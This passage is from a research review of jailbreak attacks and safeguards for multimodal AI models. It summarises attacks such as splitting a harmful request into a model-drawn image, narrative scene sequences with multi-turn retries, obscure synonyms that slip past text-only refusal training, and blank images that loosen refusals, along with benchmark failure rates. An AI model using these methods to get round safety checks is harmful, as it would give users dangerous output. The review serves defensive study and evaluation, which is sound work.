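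This explanation fits BAGEL less well, because real pictures tended to make it safer. On AdvBench, an unrelated picture cut the attack success rate by 20 points, and BAGEL's own picture of the request cut it by 10. Only noise increased attack success on BAGEL, although Wang and Huang write that arbitrary images do. Perhaps the unrelated pictures drew BAGEL's answers off the subject, while its own pictures made the harmful subject more obvious. On every benchmark, attacks succeeded less often with BAGEL's own picture than with random noise, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model trusts its own images.

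There is some evidence that the picture's content matters. In nine of ten comparisons, models gave harmful answers more often with their own picture of the request than with an unrelated picture. The tenth, Janus-Pro on HarmBench, is uncertain because the paper gives two figures for the model's own picture, 72.50% and 76.50%, and only the higher one exceeds the figure for the unrelated picture.

Wang and Huang do not report two controls that would help. The first would give the model the whole split request in text, along with a noise image, to show how much of the gain comes from having an image present. The second would replace the model's drawing with another model's drawing of the same thing, to show whether the drawing's origin matters. None of their controls used another model's images.

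They also didn't check whether harmful answers addressed the original request. In this attack, the picture has to supply part of the meaning, so a model that draws badly or misreads its own drawing may give a harmful answer to a different question. The judge would still count that as a success.

### What any image does to refusals

The noise result is less surprising given a similar finding with blank images. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to requests that never mentioned a picture. They tested 17 open models that read images and answer in text, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. The blank image clearly changed how readily the model refused in 17 of the 22 settings, making it stricter in ten and laxer in seven.

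They used 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, which let them distinguish two changes that look the same in a success rate. A model may become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may simply refuse less of everything. If H is the share of harmful requests a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

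Here z converts a share into units of the standard normal distribution. A higher d′ means the model separates the two kinds of request better, and a higher c means it refuses less overall.

The largest drop in refusals of harmful requests was in a version of LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, where the blank image cut them from 61.8% to 29.3%. It also cut refusals of harmless requests from 20.9% to 4.8%. The model's d′ hardly moved from 1.11, while c rose by 0.85, so the image made the model more permissive without making it noticeably worse at recognising harm. At the other extreme, one small Qwen model's refusals of harmless requests rose from 40.0% to 74.1%.

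An ordinary photograph had nearly the same effect as the blank image in most settings. Neutral text of the same length did not reproduce the effect in 11 of the 15 settings where the comparison was possible. Refusals also changed when the image came after the request. By then the model has already processed the request, so the image must have affected a later step, closer to the decision to refuse.

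Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing any attack that adds an image with this baseline before attributing the attack's success to the image's content. Wang and Huang's noise condition partly provides this comparison, but only for the unsplit request. Because they didn't test harmless requests, their results also can't show whether the drawing hid the harm from the model or just made the model more permissive.

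An earlier paper, *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025), reports that adding an image shifts a model's internal state in a direction associated with safe requests, even when the request is unsafe. This could explain the Janus-Pro result, but it can't be true of every model, since the blank image made more settings stricter than it made laxer. Zhang and colleagues don't know what determines the direction of the change. They did not test BAGEL or Janus-Pro, and they measured refusals rather than harm, so an answer they counted as compliant may have contained nothing dangerous.

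### An attack that tells a story in pictures

In *The Plot Twist*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) describe NarrativeAttack, in which the model draws scenes that hint at a harmful event, then picks and answers the question that fits them. They first published it in September 2025 as STaR-Attack and have since revised the paper. They tested the attack on BAGEL, Janus-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The images may not strictly be the two Gemini models' own, because Gemini 2.5 Flash doesn't generate images itself.

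The revised paper reports attack success rates between 88% and 96% on AdvBench and on 400 text requests from HarmBench. Llama Guard 4, a newer version of Wang and Huang's judge, classified each answer as safe or unsafe. Two people also labelled the answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their labels gave attack success rates of 87% and 96% on HarmBench and 95% and 99% on AdvBench.

Those labels make it unlikely that the judge's errors produced the result, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The two people agreed on 95.18% of the AdvBench answers, but they called nearly all of them unsafe, so they would have agreed on about 94% if each had assigned labels at random in the same proportions. Their agreement on HarmBench, 90.59%, was further above the 84% expected by chance.

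Unlike Wang and Huang, Guo and colleagues checked whether the answers addressed the original question. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge relevance and counted a relevant success only if an answer was both unsafe and relevant. On AdvBench, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was 88.25%, but the relevant success rate was 42.00%, so more than half of the apparent successes did not answer the question. The two rates were closer for Janus-Pro, at 94.61% and 72.64%.

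The gap can be even larger for other attacks. ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and places it in a misleading scenario, had a success rate of 86.54% on BAGEL but only 20.0% when answers had to be relevant. On Janus-Pro, no competing attack had a relevant success rate above 13.27% on AdvBench. NarrativeAttack has an advantage here that is unrelated to images, because it keeps the original wording of the question while most of its competitors change it. Its lead was much smaller against Gemini 2.0 Flash on HarmBench, where it achieved 64.0% and a text attack called FlipAttack achieved 58.5%.

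Relevance is also a fairly weak requirement. GPT-4o-mini judged only whether the answer addressed the question, not whether it was correct, so an answer counted as a relevant success could still be useless to someone who tried to act on it.

### Does it matter who drew the pictures?

The revised paper includes the test missing from Wang and Huang. Guo and colleagues gave Janus-Pro images from three sources, one of them the model itself, and the attack success rates on AdvBench were 85.00%, 83.65% and 85.38%. These rates differ by less than two points, or about nine requests out of 520. If Janus-Pro gave special weight to its own images, their success rate should have been clearly higher. The result was less clear on BAGEL, where the model's own images had the highest success rate on HarmBench.

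The design of Janus-Pro makes the first result unsurprising. *SelfThinker* (2026) explains that the model uses separate visual encoders for reading images and for generating them, so it has to read its own images through the same encoder as any other image. BAGEL is more closely integrated, but Guo and colleagues still had to feed its finished images back to it as new input.

A model's own pictures don't reliably help it with harmless problems either. *Can image generation help visual reasoning?* (2026) compared models' answers with and without a helper image they had generated. The two unified models it tested improved on different tasks. It is still unclear whether models in general can make good use of their own pictures, so an attack that relies on this ability may work on one model but not another.

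NarrativeAttack didn't always require images, whether the model's own or from another source. For Janus-Pro, Guo and colleagues put the story into a single prompt as text, images or both.

| Story given to Janus-Pro in one turn | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 74.57% | 75.80% |
| Images only | 72.12% | 74.00% |
| Text and images | 85.00% | 75.25% |

On HarmBench, the three versions did about equally well, so a text jailbreak would have worked just as well. On AdvBench, text and images together did about 10 points better than text alone. This gain could come from agreement between the text and images, from repeating the story, or from adding an image of any kind. Testing the text story with a blank image would help distinguish these explanations. Guo and colleagues say that the visual part is "not uniformly necessary for attack success".

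### Does the story have to make sense?

Guo and colleagues attribute the attack to narrative grounding. In their account, the model works out what must have happened between the scenes, which leads it to the harmful question. Their explanation resembles Luo and colleagues' argument about plans, but with a story instead of an outline.

Several results suggest that the attack can work without much of the story. For example, either scene alone worked nearly as well as both. Guo and colleagues didn't test scenes that were unrelated to each other or to the question, which would be the most direct way to find out whether coherence matters.

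The attack's question format provides some indirect evidence. The first attempt includes only the harmful question, so the model can find it without using the pictures. Later attempts add harmless alternatives, so the model must use the story to choose correctly. In the first version of the paper, most successful attacks worked on the first attempt.

That version also reports what happened on AdvBench when the number of alternatives stayed fixed.

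| Harmless alternatives | BAGEL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.28% | 89.79% |
| One | 81.00% | 58.00% |
| Three | 80.15% | 45.47% |
| Seven | 76.00% | 36.99% |

Janus-Pro became much harder to attack as it had to rely more on the story to find the question. For this model, narrative reasoning seems to hinder the attack more than help it. BAGEL became easier to attack once it had more than one question to choose from. Guo and colleagues suggest that having to choose makes a model pay more attention to the earlier scenes, or that the harmless questions help hide the harmful one, though only the first explanation depends on the story.

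The failed attacks support the same conclusion. In the revised paper, Guo and colleagues examined attacks that still failed at the highest difficulty. In about 96% of these cases, Janus-Pro had picked the wrong question, while Gemini 2.0 Flash had nearly always picked the right one and then given a safe answer. There were only 28 to 44 failures for each model and benchmark, and they came from requests for which every earlier attempt had also failed. Still, they show that a model can follow the story to its harmful conclusion without acting on it, so staying consistent with the story doesn't force it to comply.

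Some of the successes may not depend on the intended question. On HarmBench, Janus-Pro picked the intended question for 79.50% of the requests, but the judge counted 91.25% as successful attacks. So for at least 11.75% of the requests, the model gave an answer that the judge called unsafe even though it hadn't picked that question. The prompt also contains a worked example with harmful text, and replacing it with a harmless one lowered the attack's success rate against Janus-Pro. The model may have been continuing the pattern of the example, as models often do with examples in text.

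### Several turns and several attempts

In the full attack, the model draws the scenes over two turns and answers the question in a third. Compared with putting everything into one prompt, this raised the success rate on Janus-Pro from 85.00% to 94.61% on AdvBench and from 75.25% to 91.25% on HarmBench. Guo and colleagues take the difference as evidence that a unified model's workflow of making pictures and later reinterpreting them increases the risk.

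But the workflow changes the number of turns as well as the use of pictures. The text-only story was tested in a single turn. Without a test of the same story told in text over several turns, the two effects can't be separated. Multi-turn attacks also work on models that produce no images. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that conversations succeeded more often than single prompts with the same harmful aims, and that this advantage grew with the number of turns.

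On BAGEL, AdvBench attacks succeeded about equally often over several turns (92.29%) and in one (92.31%). In the first version of their paper, Guo and colleagues suggested that the conversation format might explain why extra turns affected the two models differently. Janus-Pro's format labels who said what, whereas BAGEL receives everything as one list of text and images, so a conversation looks much like a single long prompt. If that is right, the effect of extra turns depends more on how a developer formats conversations than on the link between image generation and understanding.

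The size of the effect on Janus-Pro also changed greatly between versions of the paper. The first version reported a single-turn success rate of 37.57% on AdvBench, less than half the revised figure, while the multi-turn rate was already 92.68%. The revised single prompt includes written descriptions of the scenes, which may explain part of the change. They can't explain all of it, because a prompt with images alone still reached 72.12% in the revised paper. The advantage of several turns evidently depends on how researchers construct the single-turn version.

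Retries also make the reported success rates harder to interpret. When an answer is safe, the attack tries again with more alternatives, up to a fixed limit. In the first version, retries raised the attack's AdvBench success rate on BAGEL from 66.28% to 89.60%. Some of that gain came from the later alternatives being more effective in themselves, since one gave 81.00% without retries. On Janus-Pro, where the first attempt usually succeeded, retries added only about 3 percentage points.

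*MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that a multi-turn attack may outperform others only because it has a larger search budget, which gives it more chances to succeed. Here there was also a measurement problem, because Llama Guard 4 decided both when to retry and whether the final answer counted as a success. If an attack retries until the judge calls an answer unsafe, some of the judge's false alarms will be counted as successes. The revised paper adds a test in which retries don't depend on the judge, which addresses the measurement problem but not the extra chances.

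### A flaw peculiar to unified models?

NarrativeAttack also worked on models that can read images but not draw them, when Guo and colleagues supplied the pictures. They therefore don't claim that the weakness is exclusive to unified models. They argue that a unified model makes the attack more practical because it can produce the pictures, keep them and interpret them later in one conversation. In an example they give from Google's public Gemini website, Gemini 3.5 Flash refused a direct request but answered it under the attack. This single example shows that the attack can work in a current product, but not how often it does.

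Reusing the model's own images saves only a little work, because an attacker who can upload files could make the pictures with any image generator. NarrativeAttack already relies on other models, since a separate language model writes the scene descriptions and GPT-4o writes the alternative questions. By contrast, the target model in Wang and Huang's attack prepares every part itself.

A harmful request can also be more effective as a picture without passing through a unified model. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that coded instructions succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5 40.9% of the time as images and 10.7% as text. They did not have it generate images. Safety training that works better on words than on pictures would explain this difference, and could also explain why Wang and Huang's attack worked better when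 part of the request became a drawing.

Generally weak safety training is another likely cause. In Wang and Huang's tests, BAGEL gave unsafe answers to 69.75% of the unmodified HarmBench requests, and Janus-Pro to 62.50%. Peng and colleagues attribute the poor safety of such models partly to unification. That is plausible for BAGEL, because it is much less safe than the language model it is built on.

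The case is weaker for Janus-Pro. In Peng and colleagues' tests with malicious text requests, it answered safely 63.5% of the time. They compare this with 97.8% for DeepSeek-VL-Chat, an image-reading model from the same family that has had safety training. But the version of DeepSeek-VL without that training scored 64.8%, almost the same as Janus-Pro, although it can't generate images. Janus-Pro may therefore be easy to attack because it never had much safety training. If so, adding that training could help without changing how the model uses its own images.

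## Do the failures come from consistency between modalities, or from the lack of it?

Luo and colleagues treat agreement between text and images as the weakness. The failures could instead come from a lack of consistency, because what a model learns in one modality, including when to refuse, may not carry over to another. If so, making models more consistent should make them safer.

### Drawing without being able to describe

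Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, found that a model can draw something accurately and still be unable to describe it accurately, a failure they named after the loss of language in people. In August 2025 they asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine well-known film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe the same posters in words. They checked both against a list of details, such as whether Harry Potter holds a sword. The descriptions failed about 45% of the checks and the drawings about 6%. Roughly three quarters of the errors in the descriptions were wrong or invented details, even though the researchers had told the model to put accuracy before completeness.

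It's unclear how common this is. Aerni and colleagues tested only the system that drew the posters best, leaving out Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Grok because neither could reproduce them. OpenAI hasn't published how ChatGPT-5 makes images. If it passes the work to a separate image model, the two models may have memorized different things. Aerni and colleagues accept that there may be a separate model, but think it would work from internal representations that the system could also turn into text.

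The researchers had more control in experiments on two open unified models, Janus-Pro and Harmon. They trained only the language-model part of each, so anything the models learned had to be stored there. In the first experiment, the models learned to draw 600 artificial portraits from invented names. Both then drew the right eye colour, hair colour, hairstyle and accessories most of the time. On multiple-choice questions about the same features, they were right about a third as often, barely better than the roughly 20% expected from guessing.

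The second experiment tested whether the models had only memorised pictures. Aerni and colleagues invented words for shapes, positions, background colours and patterns, and trained the models on 80% of the possible combinations. The models could also draw the combinations they had never seen, so they had learned what the individual words meant. But they couldn't reliably explain those words. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its images, but when asked which position a word referred to, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

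These models were trained only on drawing, though. The experiments show that learning to draw something doesn't teach a model to describe it, but they don't show that a gap would remain after training on both. Aerni and colleagues compare the effect to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B often can't work out that B is A. They didn't test whether a model can draw what it has learned only from text.

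Modal aphasia also concerns what a model remembers from training rather than what is in its context. In UnifiedAttack, the model writes a description and then generates an image from it, so the two can match even if the model's visual and verbal memories are poorly connected.

### Safety training that covers only words

Aerni and colleagues also tested whether this gap could make safety training fail, using pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. They first trained Janus-Pro to draw feet when given a rare expression for them. They then trained it, in text, to refuse requests for pictures of feet, including requests with deliberate misspellings, but left the rare expression out of this training.

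The model refused 89% of requests that used the ordinary word and 24% of those that used the rare expression. It never refused requests for pictures of other things. The rates varied a lot between the three training runs, but the rare expression always led to fewer refusals. The model could still draw feet in its standard image mode, which starts the answer with a marker that opens an image. The training had taught it to refuse in words, and it can't do that in this mode.

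The experiment shows that a model can still produce an unwanted picture after text-only safety training. It's weaker evidence that modal aphasia is the reason, because both requests were written in words and asked for an image, so they differed in wording, not modality. A text-only model might also refuse a familiar term and accept an obscure synonym. Aerni and colleagues could have tested whether modal aphasia was the reason by teaching the model, in text, what the rare expression means. If the model had then started to refuse, the missing verbal knowledge would have been the likely cause.

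### Are images less safe than text?

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared failures across seven tasks in *UniSAFE*. They started with descriptions of 781 harmful image results and 1,226 harmful text results, then wrote a request for each result in every suitable task, which gave 6,802 test cases. Three judge models scored the outputs, and their average ratings correlated at 0.96 with those of human annotators across 20 combinations of model and task.

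The table gives the percentage of cases in which four of the systems produced harmful output.

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | BAGEL | OmniGen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text from text | 6.2 | 36.4 | 54.5 | 44.3 |
| Text from an image | 5.5 | 26.5 | 46.1 | 32.8 |
| Text from text and an image | 12.7 | 36.0 | 42.0 | 34.6 |
| Image from text | 26.4 | 44.0 | 66.8 | 55.8 |
| Edited image | 29.0 | 51.6 | 55.0 | 44.9 |
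| Image composed from two others | 34.8 | 43.5 | Not tested | 26.1 |
| Image edited over several turns | 31.3 | 53.9 | 60.2 | 17.4 |

GPT-5 failed about four times as often when it made an image from text as when it wrote text from text. That would be expected if OpenAI had trained it more thoroughly to refuse harmful requests for text than for images. But the text and image cases cover different categories of harm, so some of the gap may come from the requests. The Gemini figures also come from two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro for text and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for images. They show that Google's products were unevenly protected, but not that a single model treats its text and image outputs differently.

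Results from Uni-SafeBench, the benchmark by Peng and colleagues, show how much the choice of requests matters. BAGEL's images were less safe than its text in *UniSAFE*, but in Uni-SafeBench it failed on 48.6% of malicious text requests and 36.4% of requests for unsafe images. The difference was much larger for JanusFlow, a relative of Janus-Pro, which failed on 83.8% of the text requests and 23.8% of the image requests. JanusFlow didn't explicitly refuse any of the image requests, so refusals can't explain its lower failure rate on them. It may have been bad at drawing what was requested.

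GPT-5's gap is probably large enough to reflect a real difference in protection. For the open models, the evidence doesn't support a general rule that images are less safe than text.

### Harm assembled from harmless parts

The four image tasks in *UniSAFE* share the same 781 target results, which makes comparisons between them fairer. In the composition task, the model receives two harmless pictures and an instruction to combine them, and only the combination is harmful. GPT-5 failed on 34.8% of these cases, compared with 26.4% when it made the image from text alone. All three judges found an increase, ranging from 4 to 14 percentage points. For Gemini 2.5, the two rates were almost the same, and the judges disagreed on which was higher. Gemini did fail more often when editing an image, whether in one step or several.

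The three open models that could compose images failed on an average of 27.6% of the composition cases and 52.7% of the plain text-to-image cases, but the two commercial systems averaged 39.2% and 35.2%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the open models often misunderstood the more complicated instructions and produced something arbitrary, which was usually harmless.

If so, a model has to understand both pictures and the instruction well enough to assemble the harmful result in order to fail this way. This supports the idea that coherence can be a liability, but not Luo and colleagues' stronger claim that coherence gets a model past its safety training. The inputs are harmless by themselves, so the model may never detect anything to refuse.

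Lee and colleagues tested whether the models could recognise harm in their own outputs by comparing the models' judgments with those of the outside judges. For many of the models, the judgments agreed only about 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues conclude that some models recognise a harmful request and still fail to block the result. That may be true in some cases, but with agreement this low, the models must often have misjudged their own outputs.

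Lee and colleagues also argue that more capable models are less safe, which would fit the coherence claim. They report correlations between capability and failure rate of 0.53 for images and 0.96 for text, but the scores they list for four models give correlations of −0.28 and 0.90. The text correlation is high either way, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

Their other example is Show-o, an open model whose failure rate on text requests rose from 15.5% to 54.1% in its second version. The first version may have looked safe because it was weak. When it received only an image, its failure rate was 0.0% and its average risk rating was 1.00, the rating for a harmless answer. Refusals score 0, so the model was apparently giving harmless answers rather than refusing. Lee and colleagues think part of the change comes from the second version's use of a different language model.

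### Does learning to make images erode refusals?

Some unified models also fail on requests that involve only text. Peng and colleagues compared three such models with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the language model on which all three were built. They gave all four models the same 630 malicious text requests. For three of the four, they also measured the probabilities of the possible first tokens of the answer.

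| Model | Safe answers | Probability of a refusal word first | Probability of the likeliest first token | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 98.1% | 94.2% | 97.1% | 0.097 |
| Show-o2 | 89.4% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Tar-7B | 66.0% | 17.3% | 85.7% | 0.537 |
| BAGEL | 51.4% | 0.002% | 28.7% | 2.880 |

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible tokens. If p(w) is the probability of token w, then:

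H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one next token, and it rises as more tokens become plausible. Qwen2.5-7B put nearly all its probability on one first token, whereas BAGEL spread its probability over many.

The first token matters because safety training in chat models mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, as Qi and colleagues found. Further training that changes how answers begin can therefore undo much of the protection, even if the model still has the knowledge it needs to recognise harm.

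Peng and colleagues suggest that unification creates a conflict between precise refusals and varied output. Generating images rewards a model for spreading probability across many possible outputs, whereas a reliable refusal requires it to concentrate probability on a few words. This explanation fits BAGEL, whose probabilities became much flatter, better than it fits Tar-7B, which still gave its first token a fairly high probability, though that token usually no longer began a refusal. Tar-7B also occasionally produced image tokens in text-only answers, so learning to make images may have interfered with its writing in other ways.

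The test is a limited measure of safety. BAGEL almost never favoured a refusal word, yet about half of its answers were safe, so a model can answer safely without opening with a refusal. Qwen2.5-7B gave refusal words a 94.2% probability, but the judge labelled only 27.3% of its answers as explicit refusals. Either some words on the list also begin ordinary answers, or the judge classed many refusals as merely safe.

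It's unclear whether unification itself caused the erosion. Show-o2 was much safer than BAGEL despite having the same starting point, so the loss depends on how developers train the model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a related model that reads images but doesn't make them, responded safely to 98.7% of the requests. It had received safety training, which might explain the difference just as well as its lack of image generation. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same language model an equal amount of further training without images, and also try adding safety examples to the image training. Peng and colleagues conclude only that current methods don't reliably preserve the original safety training.

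The refusals that remain may also depend on a request being openly harmful. Show-o2 answered 89.4% of Peng and colleagues' text requests safely but failed on 54.1% of the text requests in *UniSAFE*, which hide the harmful aim in an ordinary task such as summarising or translating. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks use different judges and cover different harms, but disguised wording probably explains much of the difference.

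A model whose general ability to refuse has partly eroded can fail whether or not it is consistent across modalities. This erosion probably accounts for much of the success of attacks on BAGEL, including part of the model's high baseline in UnifiedAttack.

### Do refusals carry over to speech and video?

Speech makes it easier to test whether refusals carry over, because a recording can contain exactly the same words as a written request. *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports early results in which models often accepted spoken requests that they refused in writing.

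Newer models do better. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven versions of speech models the same harmful requests as text and as speech, and found that they refused almost as often in speech as in text. Gemini 3 Pro even refused more often in speech (92.1%, versus 82.5% for English text). *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) also found only small differences between audio and text. Phi4 gave more toxic answers to audio, while Qwen2 gave more toxic answers to text.

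Models' protection of sensitive details didn't always carry over from text to speech. Wang and colleagues asked models to repeat, format or save details such as account numbers. Gemini 3 Pro revealed them in 23.9% of cases when the request was in text and 77.7% when it was in clear speech. But the open models revealed slightly less in speech than in text, so speech doesn't weaken this protection in every model. Evidently, a model can carry one safety rule over to speech but not another.

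Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, tested a wider range of inputs. They made 24 versions of each of 972 harmful requests, using text, images, video, speech and combinations of them. They left out cases where the model hadn't understood the input, because a model that couldn't make out a recording would otherwise have looked safe. The table shows how often six of the 11 models gave a harmful answer to a request they had understood.

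| Model | One modality | Two modalities | Three modalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% |
| Unified-IO 2 | 60.3% | 57.8% | 64.9% |

Most of the models became less safe as the input became more complicated. VITA-1.5 was among the safest with one modality but failed more than a third of the time when a request combined two. The models had understood these requests, so poor perception doesn't explain the failures.

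Pan and colleagues also scored how consistent each model's safety was across the 24 versions. With σ as the standard deviation of the model's safety scores, the consistency score is:

C = e^(−5σ)

A model that is equally safe on every version scores 1. Unified-IO 2 scored highest, at 0.83, but was the least safe model overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro came next with 0.82 and was one of the two safest. Consistency therefore helps only if the model is consistently safe, and a developer could raise this score by making the model less safe in its safest modality.

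Pan and colleagues trained separate copies of MiniCPM-o 2.6 on different sets of safety examples to see how far safety training transfers. The table gives the share of understood requests that still produced a harmful answer.

| Safety examples used in training | Text | Image and text | Speech and text | Image, speech and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% | 61.3% |
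| Text only (HH-Harmless) | 5.7% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 40.1% |
| Text only (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 7.8% | 50.4% | 36.5% | 51.8% |
| Images and text (SPA-VL) | 5.7% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 20.1% |
| Images and text (VLGuard) | 5.6% | 13.6% | 16.9% | 25.2% |

Text-only training reduced harmful answers in every test, so some of its effect transferred to other kinds of input, but the model remained much less safe with images than with text. Examples containing images worked better for both images and speech, even though they included no speech, and they protected the model in text about as well as the best text-only examples did. Developers may therefore not need safety examples for every combination of inputs. However, the datasets differ in more than their use of images, and Pan and colleagues didn't measure whether the trained models refused more harmless requests.

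This is the clearest support for the uneven-training explanation, because the weaker modalities improved after the safety training changed. But these speech and video experiments tested only how models respond to inputs, and none tested whether a model would refuse to write something and then agree to draw it.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A model may be much better at interpreting something it can currently see or hear than at recalling something it learned in another form. This could explain two results that seem to conflict. Modal aphasia, which concerns recall, suggests that knowledge transfers badly between modalities. *Omni-SafetyBench* tested interpretation and found models that understood harmful inputs and still answered them.

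Wang and colleagues tested this difference directly by giving speech models requests in a child's voice that are fine for an adult but risky for a child, such as how to use a power drill. When asked whether the speaker was a child or an adult, Qwen3-Omni answered correctly 90.0% of the time. When asked for the instructions, it mentioned the child and gave a warning or refusal in only 0.5% of cases, and answered without doing so in 98.2%. Gemini 3 Pro recognised the child's voice 83.1% of the time and took it into account in 39.5% of its answers. When the researchers added a written statement that the speaker was a child, that share rose to 85.0%. So Gemini could usually recognise a child's voice, and usually adjusted its answer when told in writing that the speaker was a child, but often failed to adjust it based on the voice alone.

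The voices were synthetic, and a child's voice is easier to notice when a model is asked a direct question than in an ordinary conversation. The researchers reminded the models that the speaker's voice and surroundings might matter, which should have made the task easier.

Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found something similar with images. In a pilot test, Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images, responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the text stated the harm but only 53.3% when the harm was in the picture. In 37% of the 200 failures they then examined, the model seemed to overlook the risky part of the picture. In the other 63%, it responded to the risky item but missed why it was a problem. In one case, it correctly identified a firearm and then explained how to swap its parts.

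Xiao and colleagues also examined the internal representations of Qwen3-VL-8B and a second model, Gemma 3 12B. They compared pairs of requests with the same harmful picture and the same aim, one with openly harmful text and one with neutral text. On their measures, the models represented the content of the two requests similarly, but the openly harmful text moved the models much further towards refusing. This suggests that refusal depends heavily on the wording, even when the model has represented much the same meaning. However, the measures projected the representations onto two chosen dimensions, which can hide other differences.

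If models can represent harm in a picture but don't act on it, strengthening the link to refusal might help. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tried this without using any harmful images for training. They compared a model's internal states on text requests it refused and text requests it accepted, and took the average difference as a "refusal direction". They then amplified this direction while the model looked at an image. If h is the internal state, r the refusal direction scaled to length one and α the strength of the change, the new state is:

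h′ = h + α(h · r)r

In most layers of the three models tested, this made the model refuse harmful images more often than harmless ones, so a refusal signal learned entirely from text carried over at least partly to images. But the method also made models refuse many harmless images, including 96.4% of them at one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

The reason was that any image, whatever it showed, pushed the model's state along the refusal direction. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that even a blank image can change how readily a model refuses. D'Incà and colleagues corrected for this shift by subtracting the average effect of plain images in random colours. With this correction and some other changes, Qwen3-VL's refusal rate on a set of video jailbreaks rose by 59.4 percentage points, although the method had used no video. They counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, which can miss safe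 answers, but an increase this large is hard to attribute to the counting.

Models can also fail to refuse text-only requests that they recognize as unsafe. In *VoxSafeBench*, Gemini 3 Flash identified 78.4% of English text jailbreaks as unsafe when asked to classify them but refused only 17.4% when asked to respond. Changing the modality seems to widen this existing gap between recognition and refusal.

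### How both explanations can be true

"Consistency" can mean that a model's text and images agree in content, or that the model refuses the same harmful requests in every modality. A model can have the first kind without the second. It may understand a picture, relate it correctly to the text and produce a matching result, but fail to refuse because its safety training taught it to react mainly to harmful words.

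A model is more likely to comply with a harmful request when its refusals are uneven or have weakened. If it does comply, the text and image are more likely to work together when their content agrees. GPT-5's composition failures probably involve both factors, because the model can combine the pictures and its safeguards often miss a harmful result when each input looks harmless.

There is stronger evidence that models comply with harmful requests because their refusals are weak than because coherence overrides those refusals. Pan and colleagues reduced failures by changing the safety training, and D'Incà and colleagues did so by strengthening a refusal signal the models already had. Neither had to make the models less coherent. Both studied models that read several modalities but answer in text, so these remedies may not work as well for models that generate images.

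Aerni and colleagues suggest letting a model draw a concept as part of its reasoning, so that it can look at the picture instead of describing the concept from memory. This remedy would connect the model's visual and verbal knowledge more closely, and testing it would separate the two accounts more clearly. If failures come from a lack of consistency, the model should refuse to draw more of what it was trained to refuse only in text. If Luo and colleagues are right, a harmless-looking draft would instead give the model one more thing to stay consistent with, and could make it easier to attack.

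## Which safeguards catch harm spread across text and images, and how do current models fare?

Developers can put checks around a model without knowing why an attack on it works. A filter that stops a forged notice with a matching photograph is just as useful whether the model produced them because of coherence, uneven safety training or an ordinary jailbreak. Its usefulness depends more on which parts of the exchange it receives and whether it can connect them.

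### Where a system can check for harm

When a user asks for something like the fake post about a flooded village fair, a system could check for harm at six points before delivering the answer.

| Check | Material it covers | Harm it can miss | Delay | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The request and any uploaded pictures | A harmful aim disguised as an ordinary task | Short, before generation starts | Nurses or journalists asking about sensitive subjects |
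| Plan | An outline or rewritten prompt | Details that appear only when the model fills the outline in | Short, but generation has to wait | Plans that mention a danger in order to avoid it |
| Text | The written answer | Anything that only the picture supplies | Little, if the check runs while the model writes | Quotations and fiction |
| Image | The finished picture | Harm that depends on the caption or the request | The full time it takes to make the picture | Medical pictures and art |
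| Pair | Text and picture together | Harm that depends on earlier turns | Until both are finished | Satire |
| Conversation | Everything so far | One harmful line among many harmless ones, or an aim spread over several conversations | Grows with each turn | Harmless requests that follow a suspicious one |

None of these checks can establish whether the field has flooded. An organiser who really has to cancel the fair might send the same request, so a filter strict enough to block the fake notice would sometimes block a real one.

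According to *InGuard* (2026), widely used image classifiers inspect a picture only after the generator has finished removing noise, so the system wastes time and computing power on images it then blocks. *InGuard* also describes FlowGuard, which inspects half-finished images and stops unsafe ones early.

Checking the text and picture together adds a further delay, because the system has to hold back the text until the picture is ready. OpenAI says the faster version of Images 2.6 takes at least six seconds to make a low-quality picture. With this check, the user would wait at least that long for a paragraph that could otherwise start to appear at once.

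Checking the whole conversation takes more computation as it gets longer. If a system rechecks everything after each of ten equally long turns, it processes 55 turns' worth of material instead of ten, unless it can store some of the earlier work. A developer can avoid delaying answers by reviewing conversations afterwards, but by then a harmful answer may already have reached the user. OpenAI does this kind of review for biological misuse, using reasoning models and human reviewers, and suspends some accounts when it detects a continuing pattern.

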